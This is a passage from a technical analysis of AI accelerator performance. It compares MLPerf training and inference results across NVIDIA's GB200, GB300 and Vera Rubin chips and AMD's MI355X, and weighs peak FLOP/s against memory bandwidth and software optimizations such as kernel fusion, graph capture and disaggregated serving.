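If utilization stays the same from one chip to the next, the speed-up on a real task should match the ratio of their peaks. MLPerf Training v6.1 allows a test of this because NVIDIA entered GB300 and Vera Rubin systems with equal numbers of chips on all seven benchmarks. Vera Rubin was roughly twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, 1.6 times as fast on GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.5 times as fast on Llama 2 70B and the image generator FLUX.1. It was 1.4 times as fast on a recommendation model and on a test that trains Qwen3.5 by reinforcement learning. The geometric mean across the seven is about 1.55.

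The peak ratio to compare with these results depends on the number format. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a blog analysis of the specifications, quotes NVIDIA's range as 1.6 to 5 times. The table uses dense per-chip peaks from the product pages for Vera Rubin, GB300 and GB200. It also includes the previous step, from GB200 to GB300, as a second test.

| Newer chip relative to older | GB200 to GB300 | GB300 to Vera Rubin |
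|---|---|---|
| Peak, BF16 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Peak, FP8 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Peak, 4-bit | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Measured in MLPerf Training | Up to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2 |

No single number format's peak ratio predicts the measured gains both from GB200 to GB300 and from GB300 to Vera Rubin. In the BF16 row, Vera Rubin's ratio of 1.6 is very close to the measured average. But the BF16 peak did not change between GB200 and GB300, even though GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast at the same scale, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. The 4-bit ratio of 1.5 is the better predictor for that step, but for the step to Vera Rubin, the 4-bit ratio is far higher than six of the seven measured results.

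Submitters now use 4-bit training recipes in MLPerf, so 4-bit is the natural choice for the newest chips. These recipes do the large matrix multiplications in 4-bit numbers but keep steps such as parameter updates in wider formats. If the compared runs used such recipes on both chips, Vera Rubin's utilization was about 83% of GB300's on DeepSeek-V3 and 60–69% on the other benchmarks. A job that reached 30% of peak on GB300 would then reach between 18% and 25% on Vera Rubin.

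Part of this drop may be temporary, since NVIDIA reports faster but unverified reruns of three of the benchmarks with newer software. Until the software catches up, a forecaster who relies on the 4-bit peak will overestimate the new chip's training performance.

When chips are used to run models, peak performance instead understates the gain. In Koparkar's provisional MLPerf Endpoints figures for Kimi K3, Vera Rubin produces about 28 times as many tokens per chip as GB300, while no peak in the table rose by more than 3.5 times.

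### Growth that comes from smaller number formats

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the best-known claim about the growth of GPU performance. It mixes number formats because it compares chips by their peak performance at the lowest precision each one supports. Its 2024 version runs from 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 chip of 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell, roughly a thousandfold gain in eight years. The P100 figure uses 16-bit numbers, while the Blackwell figure uses 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

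Blackwell's dense 16-bit peak is about 2,500 TFLOP/s, so the gain in dense 16-bit performance is about 130-fold. Using 4-bit numbers contributes another factor of 4, and skipping multiplications a factor of 2. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Huang's law implies growth of 138% a year, about twice their own estimate. They also consider it implausible that number formats can keep shrinking. Two halvings took formats from 16 bits to 4, and two more would reach a single bit.

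Epoch AI's method of weighting operations by their bits removes most of this effect. It works best when halving the bits exactly doubles the peak, but recent chips don't follow that pattern. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, GB300 kept GB200's BF16 and FP8 performance and improved only in 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Its 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, as NVIDIA also notes.

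Epoch AI rates GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which matches GB300's 4-bit peak. By that measure, GB300 offered 32% more performance per dollar than GB200 in late 2025. But Epoch AI's figures also imply that GB300 cost about 13% more, so a developer who trained in 8 bits paid more for the same peak FLOP/s. GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, and using its 8-bit peak instead of its 4-bit peak would lower that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 18%.

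### Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic

Peak FLOP/s also doesn't measure how fast a chip can get data to its arithmetic units. In the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, peak 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year and memory bandwidth by 23%. The number of operations a chip can do per byte it can fetch from memory therefore rose by about 32% a year.

The effect on speed depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches. A common approximation is

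achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I

where P is the chip's peak, B its memory bandwidth and I the number of FLOP the program performs per byte fetched. A program with a low I spends its time waiting for memory, and a higher peak does not make it faster.

A program that performs 100 FLOP per byte fetched from memory runs about 42 times as fast on Blackwell as on the P100, although peak performance rose by a factor of about 130. The P100 could fetch 0.73 TB/s, enough to supply 73 TFLOP/s of work, so its 19 TFLOP/s peak was the limit. Blackwell fetches 8 TB/s, enough to supply 800 TFLOP/s, or 32% of its BF16 peak. Training multiplies large matrices and reuses each number many times, so it performs many FLOP per byte, whereas text generation performs few.

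Vera Rubin is an exception to the trend, since its memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, about as much as its peak 4-bit performance. NVIDIA first announced a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, according to a specification table that Wccftech reproduced, but its product page now lists 19.2 TB/s.

By the formula, a program that works entirely in 4-bit numbers should run at least 2.3 times as fast on Vera Rubin as on GB300, at any value of I. The measured gains of 1.4 to 2 times are lower, so memory bandwidth does not explain the shortfall. More likely causes are that parts of training still use 16-bit arithmetic, for which the peak rose only 1.6-fold; that the links between chips sped up by about 1.7 times; and that the chip's software is still new.

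GB300 and Rubin chips each have about 280 GB of memory. A model that fills the memory of 72 GB300 chips therefore needs about 72 Rubin chips in the same number format, even though each Rubin chip has more than twice the peak 4-bit performance.

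## The view that the software stack drives progress: training

A chip's peak performance is fixed when it ships. Chip makers and the engineers who run large training systems argue that its useful speed depends mostly on later improvements to its compilers, kernels and communication libraries. According to NVIDIA, success in training "is measured in delivered FLOPs, not peak FLOPs".

System engineers see this software work as a source of progress in its own right, because it speeds up machines that customers already own. Forecasters who rely on peak performance can accept that the work matters and still treat it as upkeep that keeps utilization steady as chips get faster. The engineers' best evidence is the gain on the same chip. On 256 GB300 chips training DeepSeek-V3, throughput rose from 1,088 TFLOP/s per chip in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA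 Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. The chip's 8-bit peak stayed at 5,000 TFLOP/s, so utilization against that peak rose from 22% to 33%.

### One step of a mixture-of-experts model

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips first run a forward pass, in which they process a batch of text and predict the next tokens. In the backward pass, they work back through the model and calculate a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The chips then combine their gradients and update the parameters.

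A mixture-of-experts model adds communication between chips to both the forward and backward passes. A small router scores each token against the experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and picks a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips do the matrix multiplications and send the results back. Each token uses only some of the parameters, which reduces the arithmetic, so sending and sorting tokens take up a larger share of the step than in a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

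In its account of MLPerf Training v6.0, NVIDIA lists what took up time in these steps and how its engineers addressed it. The percentages are the company's own. MLPerf's reviewers check the finishing times of entries but not how a company divides its gains among causes.

### Waiting for the CPU

Each server also has a CPU, an ordinary processor that runs the framework. Traditionally, the CPU launches kernels on the GPU one at a time. Launching a short kernel takes about as long as launching a long one, so when there are many short kernels, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives.

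NVIDIA's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks*, from 2021, explains why this gets worse on large systems. CPUs vary slightly in how long they take over each step, and no GPU can continue until all of them have exchanged gradients, so the slowest one holds up thousands of others. To avoid this, the software records the whole sequence of kernels in advance as a compiled graph, which the GPU then runs without the CPU. On 4,096 GPUs training BERT, a language model of that period, compiled graphs alone made training 1.7 times as fast.

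Mixture-of-experts models were harder to fit into a graph. A graph normally requires the amount of data each kernel will handle to be known in advance, but the number of tokens that reach an expert is known only after the router has run. Unless the model discards surplus tokens to keep that number fixed, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to return the count before launching the next kernel. For v6.0, NVIDIA rewrote the kernels to read the counts directly from the GPU's memory and reserved a pool of memory beforehand so that the CPU no longer had to allocate any. One graph could then cover the entire step.

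These graphs take up extra memory. NVIDIA says they fit because of GB300's larger memory, and that the software would otherwise have had to use a slower configuration or discard and recompute intermediate results. GB200 has two-thirds of GB300's memory, so its owners may benefit less from the same software.

### Moving data to and from memory

A kernel normally reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back. These transfers account for little of the running time of a large matrix multiplication, but nearly all of the running time of light operations, such as rescaling a set of numbers or converting them to a shorter format.

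Engineers deal with this by fusing kernels, which means attaching the light operation to the matrix multiplication next to it so the numbers stay in the chip's registers, the small, very fast storage beside the arithmetic units. In 2022, NVIDIA fused one such operation into BERT's matrix multiplications and gained 2–4%. For v6.0 it did the same around the experts' multiplications, and scheduled the remaining reads and writes to run while the chip was multiplying.

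NVIDIA reports only a combined gain from the graphs and the fused kernels, of more than 8% on DeepSeek-V3 and 93% on GPT-OSS 20B. A 93% gain in speed cuts the time per step by 48%, so the old version spent almost half of each step on avoidable waiting and memory traffic. The smaller model probably gained so much more because its kernels do less work, so a fixed launch delay takes up more of the step.

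NVIDIA fused several of the router's small kernels and switched them from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, which made them five times as fast. Together with faster kernels for sorting tokens by expert, this sped up the whole training step by 5%. Even if the router accounted for all of that gain, it took at most about 6% of the step beforehand. Announcements often quote a kernel's speed-up, which can be much larger than the resulting speed-up in training.

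### Exchanging tokens between chips

Unless the software schedules other work, a chip sits idle while tokens travel to their experts and back. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, alternates between the forward pass of one batch and the backward pass of another, so the chip computes on the second while tokens from the first are in transit.

This schedule existed before v6.0, but the switching put a heavy load on the CPU, which cancelled part of the benefit. Capturing the whole step in a graph removed that load. NVIDIA also gave communication priority over other work on the chip and let the software postpone some gradient calculations to fill gaps. In steady running, nearly all of the exchange now overlaps with computation, and NVIDIA puts the gain at 8%.

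The method can only hide communication that takes less time than the computation running at the same time. Faster kernels shorten that computation, so less communication can be hidden and the links between chips matter more.

### Idle pipeline stages

A model like DeepSeek-V3 is too large for one chip, so engineers divide its layers into consecutive stages and give each stage to a different group of chips. Batches pass through the stages in order, and the slowest stage limits how often a batch can finish. If three stages take 10 milliseconds and a fourth takes 11, a batch can leave the pipeline only every 11 milliseconds. Spreading the same work evenly would reduce this to 10.25 milliseconds and raise throughput by about 7%.

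DeepSeek-V3 is difficult to split evenly because its first three layers have no experts and its last stage must also turn the model's internal numbers into predictions. NVIDIA moved layers between stages and ran the final multiplication in 8-bit numbers to shorten the last stage. This reduced the imbalance to below 1% and improved performance by 4%. Such imbalances matter more as other parts of the software improve, because a one-millisecond delay is a larger share of a shorter step.

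### Attention in 8 bits

Attention is the part of a language model in which each token draws on information from the others. The model multiplies two matrices to score how relevant each token is to every other, then multiplies the scores by a third matrix to combine the information. Developers of mixture-of-experts models have usually used 16-bit numbers for these multiplications, even when they used fewer bits for the rest of the model.

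For v6.0, NVIDIA used 8-bit inputs for the attention multiplications, scaled in blocks as in NVFP4. GB300's peak performance is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. NVIDIA kept the other steps of attention in their standard form and reports no loss of quality. It says the change sped up DeepSeek-V3 training overall but gives no figure. In the previous round, v5.1, NVIDIA reported that a similar 8-bit method made the attention kernel up to 1.3 times as fast on another model.

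### Adding up the gains

NVIDIA also reports that three months of software work, up to the June 2026 release of its training software, raised DeepSeek-V3 throughput on GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip, a factor of 1.27. Multiplying the itemized gains together gives almost the same factor.

| Change | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-step graphs and fused kernels | More than 8% | 1.08 |
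| Router and expert-sorting kernels | 5% | 1.13 |
| Overlapping communication and computation | 8% | 1.22 |
| Balancing pipeline stages | 4% | 1.27 |
| 8-bit attention | No figure | – |

The close match is a problem because it leaves no room for a speedup from 8-bit attention. If attention took a fifth of the step and its kernel became 1.3 times as fast, the step would speed up by about 5% and the product would be 1.34. Rounding to whole percentages could hide a gain of 1 or 2%, but not one of 5%.

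The list of changes and the total gain may describe different runs. The total compares software releases, and its record figure of 1,648 comes from a 256-chip system. The list describes work for MLPerf, where entries on DeepSeek-V3 used up to 8,192 chips. Delays caused by the CPU accumulate on larger systems, so the same graph could give a larger gain there. Some of the listed changes may also have been partly in place when NVIDIA measured the 1,298 figure.

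The items also overlap. Whole-step graphs account for part of the first 8%, and according to NVIDIA, they also made the schedule behind the other 8% work properly. If both figures include the graphs' benefit, multiplying them counts it twice.

Even with perfect measurements, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose computation takes 100 milliseconds per step, communication takes 95, and the two overlap fully, so the step takes 100. If engineers cut computation to 90 and communication to 85, the step takes 90 milliseconds and is 1.11 times as fast.

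- Measured by adding each change to the old system, faster computation gives 1.05 and faster communication gives nothing, because computation still takes 100 milliseconds. The product is 1.05.
- Measured by removing each change from the new system, faster computation is worth 1.11 and faster communication 1.06. The product is 1.17.
- Measured by making the changes one after the other, the gains always multiply to 1.11, but the order decides which change gets the credit.

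Individual gains multiply to the true total only if engineers measured them in sequence, each on top of the previous ones. NVIDIA does not say whether it measured them this way, so the total of 1.27 is much more reliable than any of the individual figures.

### Software compared with a new chip

NVIDIA also compares the throughput of 1,648 TFLOP/s with 606 TFLOP/s from earlier results on GB200, and describes the 2.7-fold difference as the gain from a single generation of hardware. The earlier results used older software, so the difference reflects both hardware and software.

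In the June 2026 MLPerf round, GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 1.42 to 1.65 times as fast as GB200 on equal numbers of chips. If the same ratio holds for NVIDIA's test, the remaining factor of 1.65 to 1.9 comes from software, which is between half and two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is rough because the MLPerf systems were much larger and different companies ran them.

Different training software can give very different speeds on the same chip. NVIDIA's engineers worked on TorchTitan, PyTorch's training library, and on JAX, a framework from Google. TorchTitan's throughput on DeepSeek-V3 rose sixfold, from 199 to 1,197 TFLOP/s per GB300 chip, and JAX's rose nearly tenfold between January and June 2026, from 418 to 4,082 tokens per second. Megatron Core's throughput rose only 1.5-fold over a similar period.

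The large speedups mostly reflect poorly optimized baselines. Digital Citizen describes the TorchTitan baseline as unoptimized, and JAX's 418 tokens per second corresponds to about 2% of the chip's 8-bit peak. These gains fit Byrnes's guess that software work can improve a careless first version far more than a tuned one.

Even after all this work, Megatron Core processed 6,338 tokens per second per chip in June, 1.55 times as many as JAX. That gap is about as large as the average gain from GB300 to Vera Rubin in MLPerf Training. In TFLOP/s, the ratio would be 1.61, because the published figures imply 260 billion FLOP per token for Megatron Core and 251 billion for JAX. Tokens per second are the safer unit when the model is the same, since they don't depend on how operations are counted.

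Older chips also became faster after release. NVIDIA's A100 entered MLPerf in 2020, and by 2022 NVIDIA had raised its per-chip speed by a factor of 1.2 on a program that learns to play Go, 1.5 on the image classifier ResNet-50 and 2.1 on a recommendation model. NVIDIA's table lists 2.7 for BERT, but the accompanying text gives 2.1 as the largest per-chip gain.

Software does not account for all of these gains. By 2021 NVIDIA was using a version of the A100 with nearly 30% faster memory. Another part of the BERT gain came from packing several short texts into one training example instead of filling the space with padding, as earlier versions did. Packing produced a 33% gain on 1,024 chips. It removed computation on padding without making any kernel faster, so it could equally count as a better training method.

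### Interconnect and scaling

Within a rack of GB300 systems, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others. Between racks, each chip's network connection carries 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second. Sending one gigabyte therefore takes about 0.6 milliseconds within a rack and 10 milliseconds between racks.

The software decides which traffic goes over the slow links. Engineers can combine several ways of dividing the work of training, such as splitting a single matrix multiplication across chips, spreading the experts across chips, cutting the model into stages, and training several copies of the model on different text. The first two cause heavy traffic in every layer, so that traffic should stay inside a rack. The copies only need to combine gradients, which causes lighter and less frequent traffic. In 2025 NVIDIA added a new ordering of these divisions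 to Megatron Core that places the copies last, and found it best for training Llama 3.1 405B on 512 to 2,496 chips.

Traffic between racks can also become congested. Ordinary Ethernet networks assign each flow of data to a single path. This works well for many small flows, but a mixture-of-experts model produces a few large bursts, and two of them may share a link while other links are idle. NVIDIA's switches choose a path for each packet based on how busy each link is, and the receiving network card puts the packets back in order. When many chips send tokens to one popular expert, the network detects the congestion and slows the senders before its buffers overflow. NVIDIA gives no separate figure for either technique.

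To combine gradients, chips normally exchange partial sums. Network switches can reduce this traffic by adding the numbers in transit, which gave NVIDIA a 17% gain on its largest BERT run in 2021.

Engineers summarize the result as scaling efficiency, the speed-up from adding chips divided by the factor by which their number grew. Dave Salvator, a director at NVIDIA, told Fierce Sensors that engineers are happy with 70% (*Latest MLPerf result bolsters Nvidia gigawatt AI factories pitch*). Published figures cover very different ranges of chip counts, so the last column of the table converts each one to an average efficiency per doubling of the number of chips.

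| System and model | Chips | Efficiency | Per doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 (Megatron Core) | 256 to 1,024 | 98.5% | 99% | NVIDIA |
| Vera Rubin, DeepSeek-V3 | 256 to 1,024 | Above 97% | 98% | NVIDIA |
| GB200, Llama 3.1 405B | 512 to about 2,500 | 90% | 95% | Fierce Sensors |
| Blackwell, Llama 3.1 405B | 512 to 5,120 | 85% | 95% | NVIDIA |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 (CoreWeave) | 2,048 to 8,192 | 69% | 83% | CoreWeave's MLPerf times |

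Vera Rubin's efficiency is above 97% partly because the comparison runs from 256 to 1,024 chips. A rack holds 72 chips, so the smaller system already fills more than three racks and the larger one fills about fourteen. At both sizes the heavy traffic can stay inside the racks, and the larger system adds mainly gradient traffic. The comparison also leaves out the loss that occurs when a model first outgrows a single rack.

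Megatron Core's 98.5% figure measures throughput per chip, so it leaves out any extra text that a larger system has to process to reach the same quality. The MLPerf figures include that extra text, which probably explains part of CoreWeave's lower efficiency.

Small models also scale less well. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, the network maker Cisco reports 76–80% scaling efficiency when it doubled the number of chips used to train language models. The models it trained, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, are a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size and give each chip less to compute between data exchanges.

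Companies can still win by adding chips despite losses of this size. In the November round, Vera Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven benchmarks. The fastest on the seventh, DeepSeek-V3, was a GB300 run on 10,240 chips, which Koparkar reports.

### Evidence from outside NVIDIA

AMD has published a similar breakdown for its own chips, covering gains on the image generator FLUX.1, in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026). Letting the compiler fuse operations across larger regions of the model gave 4.1%, and capturing the whole step as a graph gave 5.3%. Replacing the default kernels for one normalization operation gave 28%, with 3% more from further tuning.

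A 28% gain from one operation means the old kernels took up at least 22% of the training time. Normalization needs very little arithmetic, so a chip's peak performance does not reflect such a loss. AMD's listed gains, including one of only 0.5%, combine to a factor of 1.45. AMD did not enter FLUX.1 in the previous round, so there is no earlier MLPerf time to check this combined figure against.

In the seven months between v5.1 and v6.0, AMD's MI355X became 19% faster at training Llama 2 70B and 13% faster at training Llama 3.1 8B. Arunachalam and colleagues credit better kernels and the move from 8-bit to 4-bit training. Although 4-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the rate at which the chip can multiply, the two changes together raised training speed by less than a fifth.

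Much of the benefit was lost because 4-bit training requires a lot of extra work. Before each multiplication, AMD's software applies a rotation to the numbers to spread out extreme values, calculates scaling factors and packs two numbers into each byte. AMD combined these steps into one kernel to avoid repeated memory accesses. On Llama 2 70B, 4-bit training alone did not reach MLPerf's quality target, so the software switches to 8-bit numbers partway through the run to recover accuracy.

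In AMD's comparison, the MI355X is within about 5% of NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, on both language models. This suggests that AMD's software has caught up on these tasks, at least on a single server. A year earlier, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* had judged AMD to be one generation behind, because its newest chip matched Blackwell's predecessor. By June 2026 NVIDIA was selling Blackwell Ultra, so the gap between the companies' newest chips had not closed.

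Partners that entered AMD chips in v6.0 came within 6% of AMD's own times on the language models. This shows other companies can reproduce the results, but the partners ran AMD's software, so their entries don't test how AMD attributes its gains. Google (2026) entered ten results in the November round, on its own Ironwood chips and on NVIDIA's. These results compare machines at a single point in time, so measuring Google's software gains would take a second round on the same chips.

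Work on compilers and kernels by companies that don't make the chips is rarer. Tiny Corp, the developer of the open-source library tinygrad, trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD chips with its own compiler and driver, the program the CPU uses to control the GPU. In its statement for MLCommons, the company says its driver was faster than the standard one because it had less overhead, but gives no figure.

The benchmarking company KRAI found a gap in training speed that software could not close. It adapted NVIDIA's code for Llama 2 70B to Isambard AI, a British public supercomputer with NVIDIA's GH200 chips. Training took 30–35% longer there than on the same number of H200 chips. The GH200 chips drew about 510 watts during training, against 700 watts for the H200, and KRAI attributes most of the difference in speed to power. NVIDIA also lists a larger power budget among the reasons GB300 trains faster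 than GB200.

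## The view that the software stack drives progress: running models

Inference provides some of the strongest evidence for the view that the software stack is the main source of progress, because software gains have been larger there than in training. In MLPerf Inference's server scenario, NVIDIA's GB300 chips generated 2.77 times as many tokens per second with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026 as in September 2025. Over a similar period, NVIDIA's own training software became about 1.5 times as fast on the same chip. Inference leaves more of a chip's peak performance unused than training does, because the speed of generating text depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory.

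### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the model refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that each decode pass reads the parameters and the request's whole KV cache from memory but computes only one token.

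Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stores each in one byte and uses all of them for every token. It runs on a Blackwell chip, which reads 8 TB/s from memory and has a peak speed of 5 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision.

- To read a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip fetches the 70 GB of parameters once, which takes 8.75 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 2,000 × 70 billion × 2 FLOP, or 56 milliseconds at peak. Arithmetic is the limit.
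- To write one token, the chip fetches the same 70 GB, which again takes 8.75 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.028 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth is the limit, and the chip can write at most 114 tokens per second while its arithmetic units work 0.3% of the time.

Peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to decode speed. Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's 8-bit peak but only 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so it would decode 2.4 times as fast, at about 274 tokens per second. GB300 has 1.5 times GB200's 4-bit peak but the same bandwidth, so a single user would see no improvement. An export limit based only on peak FLOP/s would treat GB200 and GB300 differently even though they decode at the same speed.

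Operators use some of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching requests. One read of the parameters can serve every request in a batch, so in the example, the arithmetic for a batch of about 312 requests would take as long as the read. Real batches are often smaller because each request has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chip must read separately.

Batching works less well for mixture-of-experts models. Different tokens in a batch use different experts, so with a large batch the chips read nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters in every pass, although each token uses only 37 billion. Balancing the time spent reading parameters and doing arithmetic takes a batch about 18 times as large as a dense model needs, or roughly 5,700 requests.

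### Serving techniques

When the same chips handle both phases, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. In the example above, a 2,000-token prompt holds up every answer in the batch for as long as six decode passes. Disaggregated serving gives prefill and decode separate groups of chips, so engineers can tune each group for its own limit, but the prefill chips have to send the KV cache over the network. On NVIDIA's systems, Patel and colleagues found that disaggregation produced more tokens per chip at almost every speed per user.

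Spreading the experts over many chips shortens the time needed to read them. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 GB in 8-bit numbers. If a pass uses every expert, eight GB300 chips need about 10.5 milliseconds to read them all, while the 72 chips of a full rack need about 1.2 milliseconds. MLPerf's interactive scenario allows 15 milliseconds per token, so eight chips would have little time left for anything else. Spreading the experts over more chips also means the chips must exchange more tokens in every layer, so the technique suits racks with fast internal links.

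Multi-token prediction is a form of the guess-and-check method that Reflection used for Beam. Checking several guesses takes only one read of the parameters. In its DeepSeek-R1 entry for the interactive scenario, NVIDIA guessed up to three extra tokens per pass. If each guess had a 70% chance of being right and the first wrong guess ended the run, a pass would yield 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about 2.5 tokens on average. The gain shrinks with large batches because the arithmetic units are already busy, so wrong guesses take time from useful work.

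Routing matters most for AI agents, which send the model a growing history of the same conversation. Across 230 coding and business tasks in the MLPerf Endpoints data, NVIDIA (2026) found that the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A chip that still holds the KV cache for the earlier turns processes only the new tokens. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95% of the context in their coding-agent traffic could come from the cache. At that rate, a chip with the cache would process at most 10,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context, while a chip without it would process all 200,000. Routing software therefore weighs how much work each chip would have to do when deciding where to send a request.

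Two other techniques resemble the training methods. Engineers fuse small kernels and speed up the rest, which helps a great deal in decode because each pass is short and the fixed time needed to launch a kernel takes up a larger share of it. They also balance prompts between chips. In a common arrangement, each chip runs attention for its own share of the requests and then exchanges tokens with the experts on other chips, so all the chips wait for the slowest. If seven chips each have 1,000 prompt tokens to process and an eighth has 4,000, an even split would give each chip 1,375 and cut the wait to about a third.

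The techniques do not always combine well. On AMD's MI355X, Patel and colleagues found that many of them worked in isolation, but performance dropped when disaggregation, widely spread experts and 4-bit numbers were used together. In theory, separate groups of MI355X chips should have beaten a single server by a wide margin, yet they did worse when each user needed fast output. Patel and colleagues blame kernels and communication routines that AMD had not yet optimized for the combination. Multiplying each technique's gains in isolation would have greatly overestimated this chip's performance.

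### Six months on the same chip

NVIDIA compared GB300's results in MLPerf Inference v5.1 (September 2025) with those in v6.0 (April 2026), dividing each system's total by its number of chips.

| Model and scenario | v5.1, tokens/s per chip | v6.0, tokens/s per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
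| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

MLPerf publishes the totals, but speed per chip is not one of its primary metrics, so NVIDIA calculated the per-chip speeds and the ratios itself. The company credits the DeepSeek-R1 gains to faster and fused kernels and to better balancing of prompts. It used disaggregation, widely spread experts, multi-token prediction and cache-aware routing for the new interactive scenario, which has no earlier result. Some press accounts, including The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026), attribute the 2.7-fold gain to nearly all the techniques in both groups.

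The size of the gain also depends on who ran the system and how large it was. NVIDIA credits the server result to Nebius, a cloud company that tuned NVIDIA's software, so part of the 2.77-fold gain may reflect Nebius's skill. NVIDIA's largest entry, with 288 chips across four racks, reached 1,555,110 tokens per second in the server scenario. That is about 5,400 per chip, or 1.86 times the same v5.1 result. In the offline scenario, it reached about 8,660 tokens per second per chip, a 1.48-fold gain.

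Even the best of these results uses a small share of the chip's peak arithmetic throughput. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so generating a token takes about 74 billion FLOP. The server results therefore use about 4% of GB300's 8-bit peak in v5.1 and 12% in v6.0, not counting prompt processing. In training, NVIDIA's software raised utilization from 22% to 33% on the same chip. The argument that high utilization leaves software little room to improve is much weaker for inference, although memory bandwidth limits inference utilization to well below 100%.

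### Why tight response limits enlarge the gains

For both models in the table, the gain was larger in the server scenario than in the offline one. The server scenario limits how long users wait, and a simple model shows how such a limit magnifies the gain from a software improvement.

Suppose a decode pass takes a fixed 40 milliseconds, mainly for reading parameters, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each request in the batch. Engineers then make both parts 1.25 times as fast, so the pass takes 32 milliseconds plus 0.08 per request. If each user must receive 12.5 tokens per second, a pass may last at most 80 milliseconds. The batch can hold 400 requests with the old software and 600 with the new. The 1.25-fold speedup therefore raises throughput 1.5-fold, from 5,000 to 7,500 tokens per second.

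| Tokens per second each user must receive | Total throughput before | Total throughput after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 10,000 | 12,500 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 10,500 | 1.31 |
| 12.5 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 2.25 |
| 24 | 400 | 2,900 | 7.25 |
| 30 | Not possible | 500 | – |

The fixed part of each pass takes time that the chip could otherwise spend on more requests. As the time limit tightens, it takes up nearly all the allowed time, so any saving makes room for many more requests. In the 24-token row, the same 1.25-fold improvement produces a sevenfold gain.

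GB300's results follow this pattern. On DeepSeek-R1, its server throughput rose from 50% of its offline throughput in v5.1 to 82% in v6.0. Offline throughput grew by a factor of 1.68, and the smaller loss under the server response-time limit contributed another factor of 1.65. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for about half of the 2.77-fold gain in server throughput. On Llama 3.1 405B, server throughput rose from 76% to 96% of offline throughput.

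The server scenario will probably gain less from now on, since response-time limits reduce GB300's throughput much less than they did. Offline throughput is roughly a ceiling on server throughput when one team tunes both equally well, though NVIDIA's best server total for GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, was 5% above its best offline total.

### Why newer models and chips gain more

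DeepSeek-R1 entered MLPerf Inference in v5.1, the same round GB300 debuted in, so the 2.77-fold gain was measured from a first attempt. Engineers had already worked on Llama 3.1 405B, an older model. It also uses all its parameters for every token, so there was no traffic between experts to speed up. These differences all favor a larger gain for DeepSeek-R1, but the MLPerf results don't show how much each one contributed.

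Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on several chips over the months to February 2026. Using one model throughout separates the effect of the software's age from that of the choice of model. AMD's MI355X nearly doubled its throughput at a given speed per user in less than two months, using 4-bit numbers and the open-source serving program SGLang. The throughput of NVIDIA's B200, also with SGLang, doubled at some speeds after October 2025. The GB200's maximum throughput rose by 20% in a little over a month. The H200, an older NVIDIA chip, did not improve in four months with NVIDIA's own serving program. Patel and colleagues say the H200's software was good from the start and close to the theoretical limit for the task.

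Software gains also seem modest on some hardware. The Decoder reports that, by Intel's figures, software made the company's Arc Pro B60, a workstation GPU, up to 1.18 times as fast between v5.1 and v6.0. A forecaster who extended GB300's 2.77-fold gain over the following years would be extrapolating from the period of fastest improvement.

### The September 2026 round

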